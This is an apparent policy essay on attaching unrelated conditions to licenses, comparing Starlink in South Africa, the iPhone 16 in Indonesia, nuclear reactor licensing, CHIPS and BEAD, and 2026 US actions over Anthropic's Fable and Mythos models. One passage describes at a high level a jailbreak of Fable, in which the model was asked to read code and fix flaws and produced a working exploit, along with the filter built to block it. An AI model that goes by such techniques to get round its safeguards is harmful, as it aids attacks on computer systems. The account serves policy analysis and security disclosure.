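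Some opponents told the department that equity equivalents have no impact and only help multinationals avoid the empowerment rules. The department replied that there was little evidence for this, and that the sector code recognizes such programs. But legal recognition does not show that the programs work. A better answer would compare what the Microsoft and Dell programs achieved with what local shareholders gained from a sale of equity.

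If the ownership rule deters a company from entering the market, the 30% stake it requires is worth nothing. People also need money to buy shares, so the direct benefits of a sale may not reach a poor household in a village without broadband.

### Who gains while Starlink is absent

Established operators are the most obvious beneficiaries, because they face one fewer competitor. *ICASA takes aim at dormant telecoms licences* (Moyo, 2026) reports that in ICASA's inquiry, Vodacom, MTN, Telkom and others doubted that more network licenses would bring much benefit, while SpaceX, Amazon Leo and other satellite operators said more licenses would help rural areas. Both groups were arguing for their own interests. Telkom's view that the empowerment rules may have deterred investment is more persuasive, because more investment could mean more competition for Telkom.

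Companies with unused licenses also benefit. ICASA has issued 470 network licenses, most of them largely inactive, and approves only about 11 transfers a year. One company reported that a pair of network and service licenses cost more than R1 million (roughly $60,000), plus a fee of R84,738 for each transfer. SpaceX complains that this system makes existing operators the first judges of whether a competitor may enter. A small rural internet provider might be unable to afford the price, though SpaceX easily could.

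Rival satellite services have more time to win customers. McLeod (2025) reported that communications lawyer Dominic Cull expected Starlink to launch after its rivals, possibly years later. According to Diko's statement, Q-KON, Liquid, Vox and Paratus already bring satellite broadband to South Africans through arrangements that comply with the rule. South Africans can therefore buy satellite internet without Starlink, but they lose a competitor that might have offered better prices or coverage. The loss is probably greatest in rural areas where laying cable is not feasible. ISS Today quotes Cull as calling Starlink "a potential game changer" there.

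### Indonesia and the iPhone 16

Indonesia requires a local-content certificate for 4G and 5G phones, and the iPhone 16 needed a score of 40%. A company could earn the score by manufacturing phones in Indonesia, developing software there or investing in local innovation. Apple had no phone factory in the country. It chose the innovation route and set up academies that train software developers.

In October 2024, Indonesia's industry ministry announced that Apple could not sell the iPhone 16. It said Apple had invested about 1.48 trillion rupiah of the 1.71 trillion it had promised, a shortfall of roughly $15 million. The ministry soon wanted much more. Apple reportedly offered $10 million and then $100 million. The ministry rejected the second offer as unfair, citing the far larger investment by Apple's suppliers in Vietnam.

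In January 2025, Indonesia's investment minister announced that Apple had committed to a $1 billion plant on the island of Batam to make AirTags, its small tracking devices. The industry minister refused to count the plant toward the local content requirement because an AirTag is an accessory, not a phone part. His ministry also estimated the actual investment at closer to $200 million. Apple had the investment minister's support but still could not sell its phone, because the industry ministry controlled the required certificate.

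The two sides reached a deal on February 26. The industry ministry said it was worth more than $300 million and covered training and research as well as the AirTag plant. On March 7, the ministry issued certificates for 20 Apple products, including the iPhone 16. The phone went on sale on April 11, almost seven months after its launch elsewhere.

During the ban, travelers could still bring in phones for their own use if they paid the tax. The ministry estimated that people had privately imported about 9,000 iPhone 16s by late October. By its count, Apple sold about 2.6 million phones in Indonesia in 2023, or more than 200,000 a month, so private imports replaced only a small part of normal sales. However, the estimate covers only the first weeks and leaves out smuggled phones.

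According to official figures, Indonesia's phone imports fell from about 62 million in 2013 to about 11 million in 2017, while domestic production rose from about 100,000 to about 60 million. The local-content rule for 4G phones came in during those years, but so did tighter import controls, and the figures don't separate their effects. The factories create jobs, but they mostly assemble imported components, which does not make Indonesia a producer of chips or screens. The figures also don't show how much more Indonesians paid for their phones.

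Apple's case is even weaker evidence for industrial policy, since Apple got its certificate through the innovation route, without a phone factory. The ministry may not be able to repeat the deal, because in July 2025 Indonesia agreed to exempt American companies from local-content requirements as part of a framework for a trade agreement with the United States.

### What the states obtained and what users lost

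| | Starlink in South Africa | iPhone 16 in Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition | 30% local ownership | 40% local-content score |
| What the state obtained from the company | No stake and no investment through a license | Promises worth more than $300 million |
| What users lost | Licensed access to Starlink, with no end date | Normal sales for almost seven months |
| Who could change the terms | Parliament, or ICASA if its reading of the Act is wrong | The industry ministry |

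On these terms, Indonesia did better. Its buyers could still choose an older iPhone or another brand while they waited, and Apple promised to invest about twenty times the original shortfall. But a promise is worth less than completed investment, and Apple or its suppliers might have made some of that investment anyway. South Africa's result looks worse if only Starlink is counted, but the ownership rule also applies to every other individual licensee, and a special deal for SpaceX could have weakened it.

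Indonesia's demand was negotiable, which allowed a deal but made the required investment hard to predict. Google, whose Pixel phones the ministry also blocked, could not have learned from the 40% rule alone how much investment would satisfy officials. South Africa's rule sets the same figure for every applicant, but ICASA's reading does not allow an alternative that both sides might prefer. The equity-equivalent formula could allow one without negotiating the amount with each company, because 4% of revenue is a published target. Officials would still have to decide which projects count toward that target.

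### How far the comparison carries to AI

Phone companies need shops, customs clearance and access to mobile networks, so Indonesia could stop most ordinary sales. Starlink's satellites already pass over South Africa, but its customers need dishes and the service uses local radio spectrum. Even so, ICASA has had to investigate reports of unlicensed Starlink service. ICASA's June notice allows for a ground station outside the country, provided the applicant can show how lawful interception would work.

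An AI developer can serve customers over the internet from another country, without any of this local equipment. If a government refused a license because the developer would not sell 30% of a local subsidiary, some residents would probably use the model anyway, without a safety review. Indonesia did not take a similar risk when it blocked the iPhone 16, because nobody suspected the phone was dangerous.

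Governments would still have some leverage over AI companies. They can block websites, stop payments and ban local businesses from buying an unlicensed service. A bank or hospital is unlikely to build its systems around a model it cannot legally use.

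## Labor and climate conditions: delay and divided attention

A government may have enough leverage to make developers accept extra conditions, but its officials still have to check compliance. If an AI regulator also had to enforce conditions on wages and wind power, this work would compete with the safety review for staff, money and senior officials' attention. Reviews could take longer, and the regulator might judge more hastily whether a model is dangerous.

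### How countable work crowds out the rest

If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will probably spend more time on the basic skills being tested and less on creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use this example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to introduce a general model of jobs with several tasks.

In the model, a worker divides effort among the tasks, and the employer has only an imperfect measure of how well each one went. Suppose the employer raises pay by α for every unit of measured performance on a task. Errors in the measure then make the worker's pay partly a matter of luck. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the cost of that risk for each task is

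½rα²σ²

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the errors. A strong reward is therefore cheap where measurement is accurate and expensive where it is poor. But if the employer rewards only the task that is easy to measure, the worker takes effort away from the other one.

Union jobs are easy to count, and an official can report within weeks that a developer has hired 400 union electricians. Judgments about whether a model is dangerous are much harder to grade. Most models would cause no disaster even after a careless review, so a careful reviewer and a careless one may have the same record for years.

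Suppose a reviewer has 100 hours for each application, and the credit for each task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. If superiors give twice as much credit for jobs, because they can see the jobs, the reviewer maximizes 2√j + √s, where j is hours spent on jobs and s is hours spent on safety. The reviewer earns the most credit by spending 80 hours on jobs and 20 on safety. Before the government added the jobs condition, the reviewer spent all 100 hours on safety. Doubling the staff would raise the safety hours only to 40, unless the government reserved the new staff for safety.

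Government reviewers rarely earn bonuses, so the effect would be weaker in practice. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the model to federal agencies and notes that Congress has blunter tools, such as unpleasant hearings and budget cuts. But a regulator that expects a hearing about missing union jobs has a similar reason to spend time on labor conditions.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it can be best to pay a fixed wage and reward neither task. A legislature could do something similar by not asking the regulator for monthly job totals. They also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Here, that would mean the people who test models would not also handle labor conditions.

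### Which goal loses

Biber predicts that agencies will neglect hard-to-measure goals that interfere with more measurable ones. How much a second goal divides an agency's attention depends largely on whether work on one goal helps with the other. An inspector who visits a data center to check its protection against theft could check its backup power on the same trip, but reading a union contract doesn't help anyone judge whether a model can design a pathogen.

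An agency's sense of its main job also affects which goals it neglects. The U.S. Forest Service must provide timber, grazing and recreation while protecting wildlife, and critics have long accused it of putting timber first. Timber is easy to measure, but rare animals are often hard even to find. Biber argues that an agency's history and its staff's professional training can also discourage it from developing better measures of the goals it neglects.

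For an AI regulator, these two influences would pull in opposite directions. Safety would be its main job, but it is hard to measure, while the side goal of union jobs is easy to measure. The outcome would probably depend on who controls the regulator's budget and its staff's careers. If safety specialists are in control, the labor condition may become paperwork that nobody checks. If control lies with politicians who want to announce new jobs, the safety review is more likely to suffer. Supporters of bundling should worry about both outcomes, since an unenforced wage condition does little for workers.

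Ranking the goals would help, but it has drawbacks. Lee (2019) warns that an agency told to put its core mission first will become selective in its attention. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* similarly finds that ranking goals or separating them within an agency can lead to neglect or poor coordination. It also finds that staff in agencies with conflicting roles are generally less certain how their work serves the agency's priorities.

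### Heat pollution and nuclear licenses

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed American reactors until 1975, at first concentrated on radiation. In December 1966, a company set up by ten utilities applied to build the Vermont Yankee reactor on the Connecticut River. New Hampshire, Vermont and Massachusetts offered evidence that the plant's warm cooling water would harm fish, including salmon, and leave the river less able to absorb treated sewage. The licensing board refused to consider this evidence.

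In *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the refusal. The Atomic Energy Act referred to public health and safety, but the judges concluded that Congress had meant only protection from radiation. They ruled "with regret", because leaving the issue until after construction could force a choice between damaging the river and losing needed electricity.

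The river did get some protection. On the last day of the hearing, the company announced that it would add cooling towers, presumably because the states were tightening their own water standards. The AEC then reviewed the towers only for their effect on radiation safety.

Congress had meanwhile passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which from January 1970 required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission took 11 months to issue its full rules for applying the act. Under those rules, hearing boards would consider environmental issues only if a party or staff member raised them, and would not consider nonradiological issues at all in cases announced before March 1971.

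Opponents of a nuclear plant on Chesapeake Bay challenged the AEC's rules. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the AEC's reading made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC had to weigh environmental harm itself and could not use delay or cost as an excuse not to. The AEC's reading fits Biber's prediction that an agency will neglect a secondary goal that gets in the way of its main one. The ruling changed what a reactor license was for, much as a legislature could add preventing harm to children to the purposes of an AI license.

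### The slowdown after Calvert Cliffs

The AEC did not appeal. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, said in August 1971 that the agency would evaluate each plant's total environmental impact, including heat, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8*. The magazine *Resources* counted 97 reactors with license applications pending, about a third of them already under construction. The AEC stopped work at only a few of these sites, but its staff now had to review plants they had thought nearly finished.

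The AEC continued to license some nuclear plants during the 18 months when, according to Wikipedia's article on the case, all licensing halted. Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, a study of 116 reactors, lists nine construction permits and six operating licenses that the AEC issued in 1972, in the middle of that period. For about a year, Congress also let the AEC issue temporary operating licenses without an environmental review because it feared power shortages.

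The slowdown was still serious. Companies that applied for a construction permit in 1967 waited 13 months on average, and those that applied in 1970 waited almost 38. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* puts the ruling's immediate effect at two extra years of construction time. Cohen's figures show permit times rising by about the same amount, but Cohen attributes part of the rise to a surge in applications. The average wait fell to 24 months for companies that applied in 1972. Much of the delay therefore came from adding a new duty to cases already under way, and it shrank as the AEC learned to do the reviews.

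A complete but shorter halt came in August 1976, after an appeals court faulted the environmental reviews of nuclear waste and fuel reprocessing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing from the AEC, stopped issuing permits and licenses for three months. The Supreme Court later reversed the ruling. Federal auditors thought one affected project, Hartsville in Tennessee, had lost about seven months in all. They also blamed ordinary slowness at the NRC, which had taken 33 days to publish a short routine notice.

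### Which reviews took time and which changed plants

Cohen estimated how much longer a permit took when opponents contested a particular issue, controlling for the year of the application. The table lists those estimates alongside the formal outcomes of the objections.

| Contested issue | Extra months | Objections | Rejected or left for elsewhere | Major success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | 6.4 | 25 | 21 | 2 |
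| Cooling and other environmental effects | −2.2 | 22 | 14 | 2 |
| Radiation in normal operation | 0.5 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Accidents | 11.2 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Quality control, evacuation and security | 7.1 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

By these estimates, an uncontested application from 1970 would take about 29 months. A dispute over the environmental impact statement would raise that to 35 months, and a dispute over accidents to 40. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of about three months, and the two effects estimated to be near zero may well be zero. Opponents may also have chosen to dispute accidents in applications that would have taken longer anyway.

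Still, environmental goals probably did not overwhelm the safety review. Cohen concludes that the commission remained mainly a safety regulator and spent as little effort as it could on issues outside its central mandate. The long delays came mostly from its uncertainty about accidents. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 suggested that this uncertainty was justified, and a faster review would not have removed it.

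*Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found something similar in 24 later projects. Safety issues were a cause of licensing delay 16 times, environmental issues 12 times and antitrust once. Seven of the 12 environmental delays concerned geology and earthquakes, including whether the ground under the reactor was stable. These were safety questions, so a count of "environmental" delays overstates how much time went to unrelated goals.

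It is harder to say whether the environmental reviews improved decisions. At the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, the AEC followed the Environmental Protection Agency's advice and ordered cooling towers, although the company had to redesign and rebuild many parts of the plant. At Nine Mile Point in New York, opponents won the right to argue that energy conservation could make a new reactor unnecessary. Cohen counts this as one of the major successes in the table. The opponents were right to raise the question, but the board approved the plant anyway. Shortly afterward the utility postponed it by a year because demand for electricity had fallen.

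Formal outcomes understate the effect of objections. Boards rejected every complaint about accidents as unsuitable for an individual case, but objections to emergency cooling systems contributed to stricter rules for all commercial reactors. Reviewers may have prepared more carefully when they expected opposition.

### The separate antitrust review

In December 1970, Congress made an antitrust review mandatory for new reactors. The Justice Department and commission staff examined the utility's market power separately from the safety and environmental reviews. Market power has no effect on whether a reactor leaks, so the antitrust review was closer to an unrelated condition than the heat review was.

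Cohen found that the antitrust review had affected the timing of construction in only one case since 1970, and then for a few months. But putting antitrust on a separate track did not always protect the safety review from delay. Ehrlich reports that, at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, the NRC believed the utility had prolonged the safety review in the hope of getting better antitrust terms.

The antitrust review also did little for competition. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, concludes that the review missed the central economic issues and helped electric utilities act more like a cartel. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress dropped the review for new applications. This case suggests that a safety regulator can take on an unrelated goal without much delay if it keeps that work separate, but may do the work badly.

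The comparison with AI is limited in two ways. First, reactor reviews took years, so a three-month halt added relatively little, but the same halt could use up most of an AI model's lead over its rivals. Second, the nuclear environmental reviews dealt with harm from the plant itself, so engineers who understood its cooling system had some relevant expertise, whereas model testers would have none for judging wages on a building site.

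### Childcare and the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories in the United States. Congress required builders to pay prevailing wages. In February 2023, the Commerce Department also required companies that wanted more than $150 million to submit a plan for giving factory and construction workers access to childcare. The department strongly encouraged agreements with construction unions.

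Two months later, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein used the program as an example of "everything-bagel liberalism". Klein, a liberal himself, argued that governments run by liberals add so many worthy goals to a single project that it becomes slow or impossible to finish. Each addition looks reasonable by itself, and nobody has to decide which goals matter most.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, defended the childcare plans as part of the program's main purpose. Chip companies were short of workers, and she argued they could not attract and keep enough women without childcare. If she was right, the childcare condition was related to building and running the factories. The department also let each company choose how to provide the care.

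The department announced its first preliminary award in December 2023 and the first multibillion-dollar ones in early 2024. Its final agreement with TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, came in November 2024, 27 months after the act. In that time, officials had to set up an office, examine companies' finances and negotiate payments that depended on construction milestones. The dates do not show how much of the wait, if any, was due to the childcare requirement.

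Other evidence suggests different bottlenecks. In July 2023, before it had an award, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory because it could not find enough skilled workers to install equipment. This supports Raimondo's worry about labor, though providing childcare would not have produced specialist technicians in time. In October 2024, Congress exempted many of the subsidized projects from federal environmental review, which suggests that lawmakers saw the review as a larger threat to the schedule.

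The terms did not deter companies either. Makers of the most advanced chips asked for more than $70 billion, and the department planned to give them about $28 billion. Klein's criticism is stronger as a warning about the combined burden than as an account of the childcare plan, because someone still had to write and read every plan.

### Labor and climate terms in BEAD

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) has $42 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. States choose the companies that build the networks, and the Commerce Department approves the states' plans. The original rules required companies to describe their record on labor law and their plans for a skilled workforce, and required states to explain how the networks would withstand floods, fires and other climate risks.

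| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Congress creates the program |
| May 2022 | The department publishes its rules, including the labor and climate terms |
| June 2023 | States learn how much money they will get |
| December 2023 | Deadline for states' initial plans |
| January 2025 | Three states have approval for their final plans |
| June 2025 | The department removes the labor and climate terms and orders new bidding |
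| November 2025 | The department approves the first plans under the new rules |

The program had not connected a single home by the time the department rewrote the rules. In 2025 Klein went through the program's 14 steps on Jon Stewart's podcast as an example of government that cannot deliver. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, replied that much of the process came from the bipartisan deal needed to pass the law, not from liberal officials adding favorite causes.

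The timeline partly supports Ramamurti. Half of the 38 months between the law's passage and January 2025 had passed before the states knew how much money they would get, largely because Congress had tied the amounts to new maps of internet coverage. States then had to let companies and local governments challenge the lists of eligible homes before they could choose builders. They would have had to do this even without the program's labor and climate terms.

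But extra goals did cause some of the delay. Virginia and the department argued for months over whether the state had to name a price for its low-cost internet plan. In Virginia, affordability was more contentious than labor or climate, and Congress had invited the dispute by requiring a low-cost plan while forbidding the department to regulate prices.

Evan Feinman, who ran the program until March 2025, conceded part of the criticism. In a farewell message, he urged colleagues to press for removing needless requirements, but also for letting states choose the best connections. He feared that the new administration would push rural areas toward satellite service when they could have had fiber.

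The June 2025 rewrite is a poor test of how much the labor and climate terms had delayed the program. The first approvals came only five months later, but by then the states had finished most of their mapping and planning. The new rules also dropped the preference for fiber, which made it easier for satellite companies to compete. The rewrite itself caused delay, because the three states with approved plans had to run another round of bidding, so a goal can slow a program both when one administration adds it and when the next removes it.

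### From subsidies to licenses

Companies that disliked the CHIPS and BEAD terms could turn down the money, so heavy demand for chip subsidies is weak evidence that AI developers would accept similar terms in a license. TSMC could also start building in Arizona long before it received an award. A developer that needs a license cannot release its model before getting one, so an equally slow licensing office would delay the release.

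The experience inside the agencies applies better to AI licensing. Officials have to write guidance, read plans and settle disputes whether they are granting money or permission. Labor terms also fit naturally in programs that paid for construction, whereas an office that tests AI models would need new staff to judge those terms. The European Commission's unit had 36 people in August 2026. Moving six people in a unit that size to work on wages and electricity contracts would cut its capacity for safety work by a sixth until it could hire replacements.

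## What approvals and refusals tell the public

A hospital choosing an AI model can't repeat weeks of government testing, so it has to decide how far to trust the regulator's verdict. Regulatory credibility is the justified belief that a regulator approves systems because they are safe, refuses them because they are dangerous, and will hold the next applicant to the same stated rules. Licensing conditions unrelated to safety can weaken any part of this belief, even if the regulator's testers do their work well.

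### A hundred applications

Suppose developers submit 100 AI systems, and 10 of them are unsafe. A regulator that considers only safety refuses nine of the unsafe systems and, by mistake, five safe ones. Nine of its 14 refusals (64%) are correct. It approves the other 86 systems, including the one unsafe system it missed.

The government then adds a local-ownership rule, and 17 developers with safe systems won't meet it. The regulator still catches the same nine unsafe systems, but it now refuses 31 applications, so only 29% of refusals involve an unsafe system.

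Unrelated goals could also lead officials to approve unsafe systems. Suppose there is no ownership rule, but officials approve three of the nine unsafe systems because the developers offer commitments such as new factories. The share of approved systems that are unsafe then rises from 1 in 86 to 4 in 89.

| | Refusals | Unsafe share of refusals | Approvals | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
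| Safety only | 14 | 64% | 86 | 1 |
| Ownership rule stops 17 safe systems | 31 | 29% | 69 | 1 |
| Commitments rescue 3 unsafe systems | 11 | 55% | 89 | 4 |

The ownership rule makes a refusal weaker evidence that a system is unsafe, even though it doesn't make the tests worse. The safety-only regulator refuses 90% of unsafe systems and about 6% of safe ones, so an unsafe system is 16 times as likely to be refused as a safe one. With the ownership rule, the regulator refuses about 24% of safe systems, and an unsafe system is less than four times as likely to be refused as a safe one.

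Publishing the reasons for decisions would repair most of this damage. If the regulator announces that 17 systems failed only on ownership, the public can disregard those refusals, and the share of correct refusals among the rest returns to 64%. This helps less when companies win approval by making unrelated commitments, because officials won't announce that they overlooked a danger in return for a promised factory.

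Wrongly suspecting a regulator of trading approvals for commitments can cost developers money. Suppose an insurer thinks the regulator is equally likely to be honest or to make such trades. It should then expect about 2.8% of approved systems to be unsafe, more than twice the honest regulator's true rate of 1.2%. If the insurer bases its prices on the higher figure and the regulator is in fact honest, it will overcharge developers of safe systems.

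Developers may also spend less on safety if they doubt that future decisions will depend on it. Suppose $25 million of extra safeguards would raise a developer's chance of approval from 50% to 90%, and approval is worth $100 million more than refusal. The safeguards are then worth $40 million to the developer, so it buys them. If it thinks officials will decide half of all applications on grounds other than safety, the safeguards are worth only $20 million, less than they cost, so it doesn't buy them.

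All these figures are invented, and nobody has real ones for AI licensing. But the U.S. government has made several decisions since 2025 that left outsiders unsure whether the decisions were judgments about danger.

### The license requirement on Mythos and Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable, meaning a way around its safeguards. He mentioned it during a call about an unrelated topic.

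At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying.

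Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Such a notice takes effect at once, without a public draft or comments.

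Both provisions fit the order poorly. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as not being an export, and companies had relied on that ever since. Section 744.22 also concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to a British nurse and a Russian officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model's technology. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face and the facts unclear. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

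Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that Lutnick had given no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read particular code and fix the flaws. Amazon's researchers had used it to find vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that exploited one. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company argued that no leading developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

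David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the government's side, saying that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Accounts of that Friday's events conflict. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

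### How the restrictions ended

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He kept the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*).

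The department withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

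By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for government testing and research.

All of these terms concern security, and no unrelated condition is publicly known, but a few phrases are vague enough to cover one. Anthropic promised teams to work on "shared government priorities", though under the heading of AI security research. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests, which could mean many things.

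### Whether the order was punishment

Many observers suspected, with reason, that the June order was politically motivated. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused Pentagon contract terms that allowed "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is fighting in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown the company out of the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

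Officials also talked about the dispute in personal terms. "They screwed us," one told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be the answer. Enlisting a cybersecurity expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat" also counted against the company, though an expert's politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak works.

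There is also good evidence on the other side. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing power, so it had little to gain by exaggerating. The Decoder reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials. Officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, when they learned that a foreign organization with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic says the company ended that access without needing the threat. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic since the Pentagon dispute, and one of its officials called the two matters completely unrelated.

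Anthropic had also warned publicly about how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought a company describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. The controls lasted 18 days, and a government intent on punishing Anthropic could have kept them in place for longer. Even the Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of using federal power against its enemies, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

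The evidence points more to a rushed security decision by officials who already distrusted Anthropic than to a planned punishment. But an outsider could not have been confident of that in June. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether he was watching a legal campaign against the company or extreme national-security hawkishness.

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which appear in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all of them against one standard, what would justify lifting the requirement, and who would decide. A regulator with clear, published criteria could have pointed to most of the answers on the day of the order.

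It was hard to learn anything about safety from the government's decisions on Fable. A person close to Anthropic says that the government helped test Fable and approved its launch. If so, officials reversed themselves within three days, and customers who had trusted the approval lost the product. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the reversal was not based on a finding by the government's own testers that Fable was poorly protected.

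Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had overreacted wildly and said defenders use the technique. If they are right, the order misled anyone who concluded from it that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals, and the cause was broad discretion rather than bundling. If officials with the same discretion could also impose unrelated conditions, people would have one more possible explanation to consider for every decision.

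The terms of withdrawal also leave the future uncertain. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that the threat of another shutdown could hurt the sale. A company in that position has a strong reason to agree to the next request, whether or not it concerns safety.

### The wait for GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, citing security, asked it to limit the model to partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. It launched the model publicly on July 9, after CAISI did more testing and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

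Officials treated Anthropic's rival OpenAI similarly, which weakens the theory that they were acting only out of hostility to Anthropic. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

Citing one unnamed source, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had approved GPT-5.6's July launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Depending on which account is right, the government either gave no verdict on the model or gave one without publishing its reasons. In either case, a hospital would learn little from the launch about the model's safety.

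*Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials. Altman didn't say what they were. He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and the changes may all have been sensible security fixes, but nobody outside the talks can check whether they were.

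The selection of partners also drew complaints that it was unfair and opaque, Thomas and colleagues report. A company with early access to a strong model has an advantage over competitors without it. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other party's.

During the preview, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI might give the U.S. government a 5% stake in the company, as discussed in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The talks were at a very early stage, and the idea was for other AI companies to give similar stakes. OpenAI presented the plan as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. Altman later said there had been "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports. There is no evidence that officials asked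 for the stake or that it affected the release. A deal would probably need an act of Congress.

The offer still shows how a generous commitment can undermine an approval. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, so a 5% stake would be worth about $48 billion. If refusing a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose almost $5 billion on its own shares. Equal stakes in every AI company would remove the reason to favor one over another, but would give officials a financial reason to approve all of their models. People who think the public deserves a share of AI's profits may still not want the licensing authority to hold the shares.

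### A price on chip licenses

Ball found the order against Anthropic especially odd because the same administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China. Those sales also need a license from the Commerce Department, and in their case the government openly took money.

The controls exist to keep powerful chips from strengthening China's military and its AI developers. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from shipping its H20 chip to China, but it later reversed the decision. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers for a 25% share.

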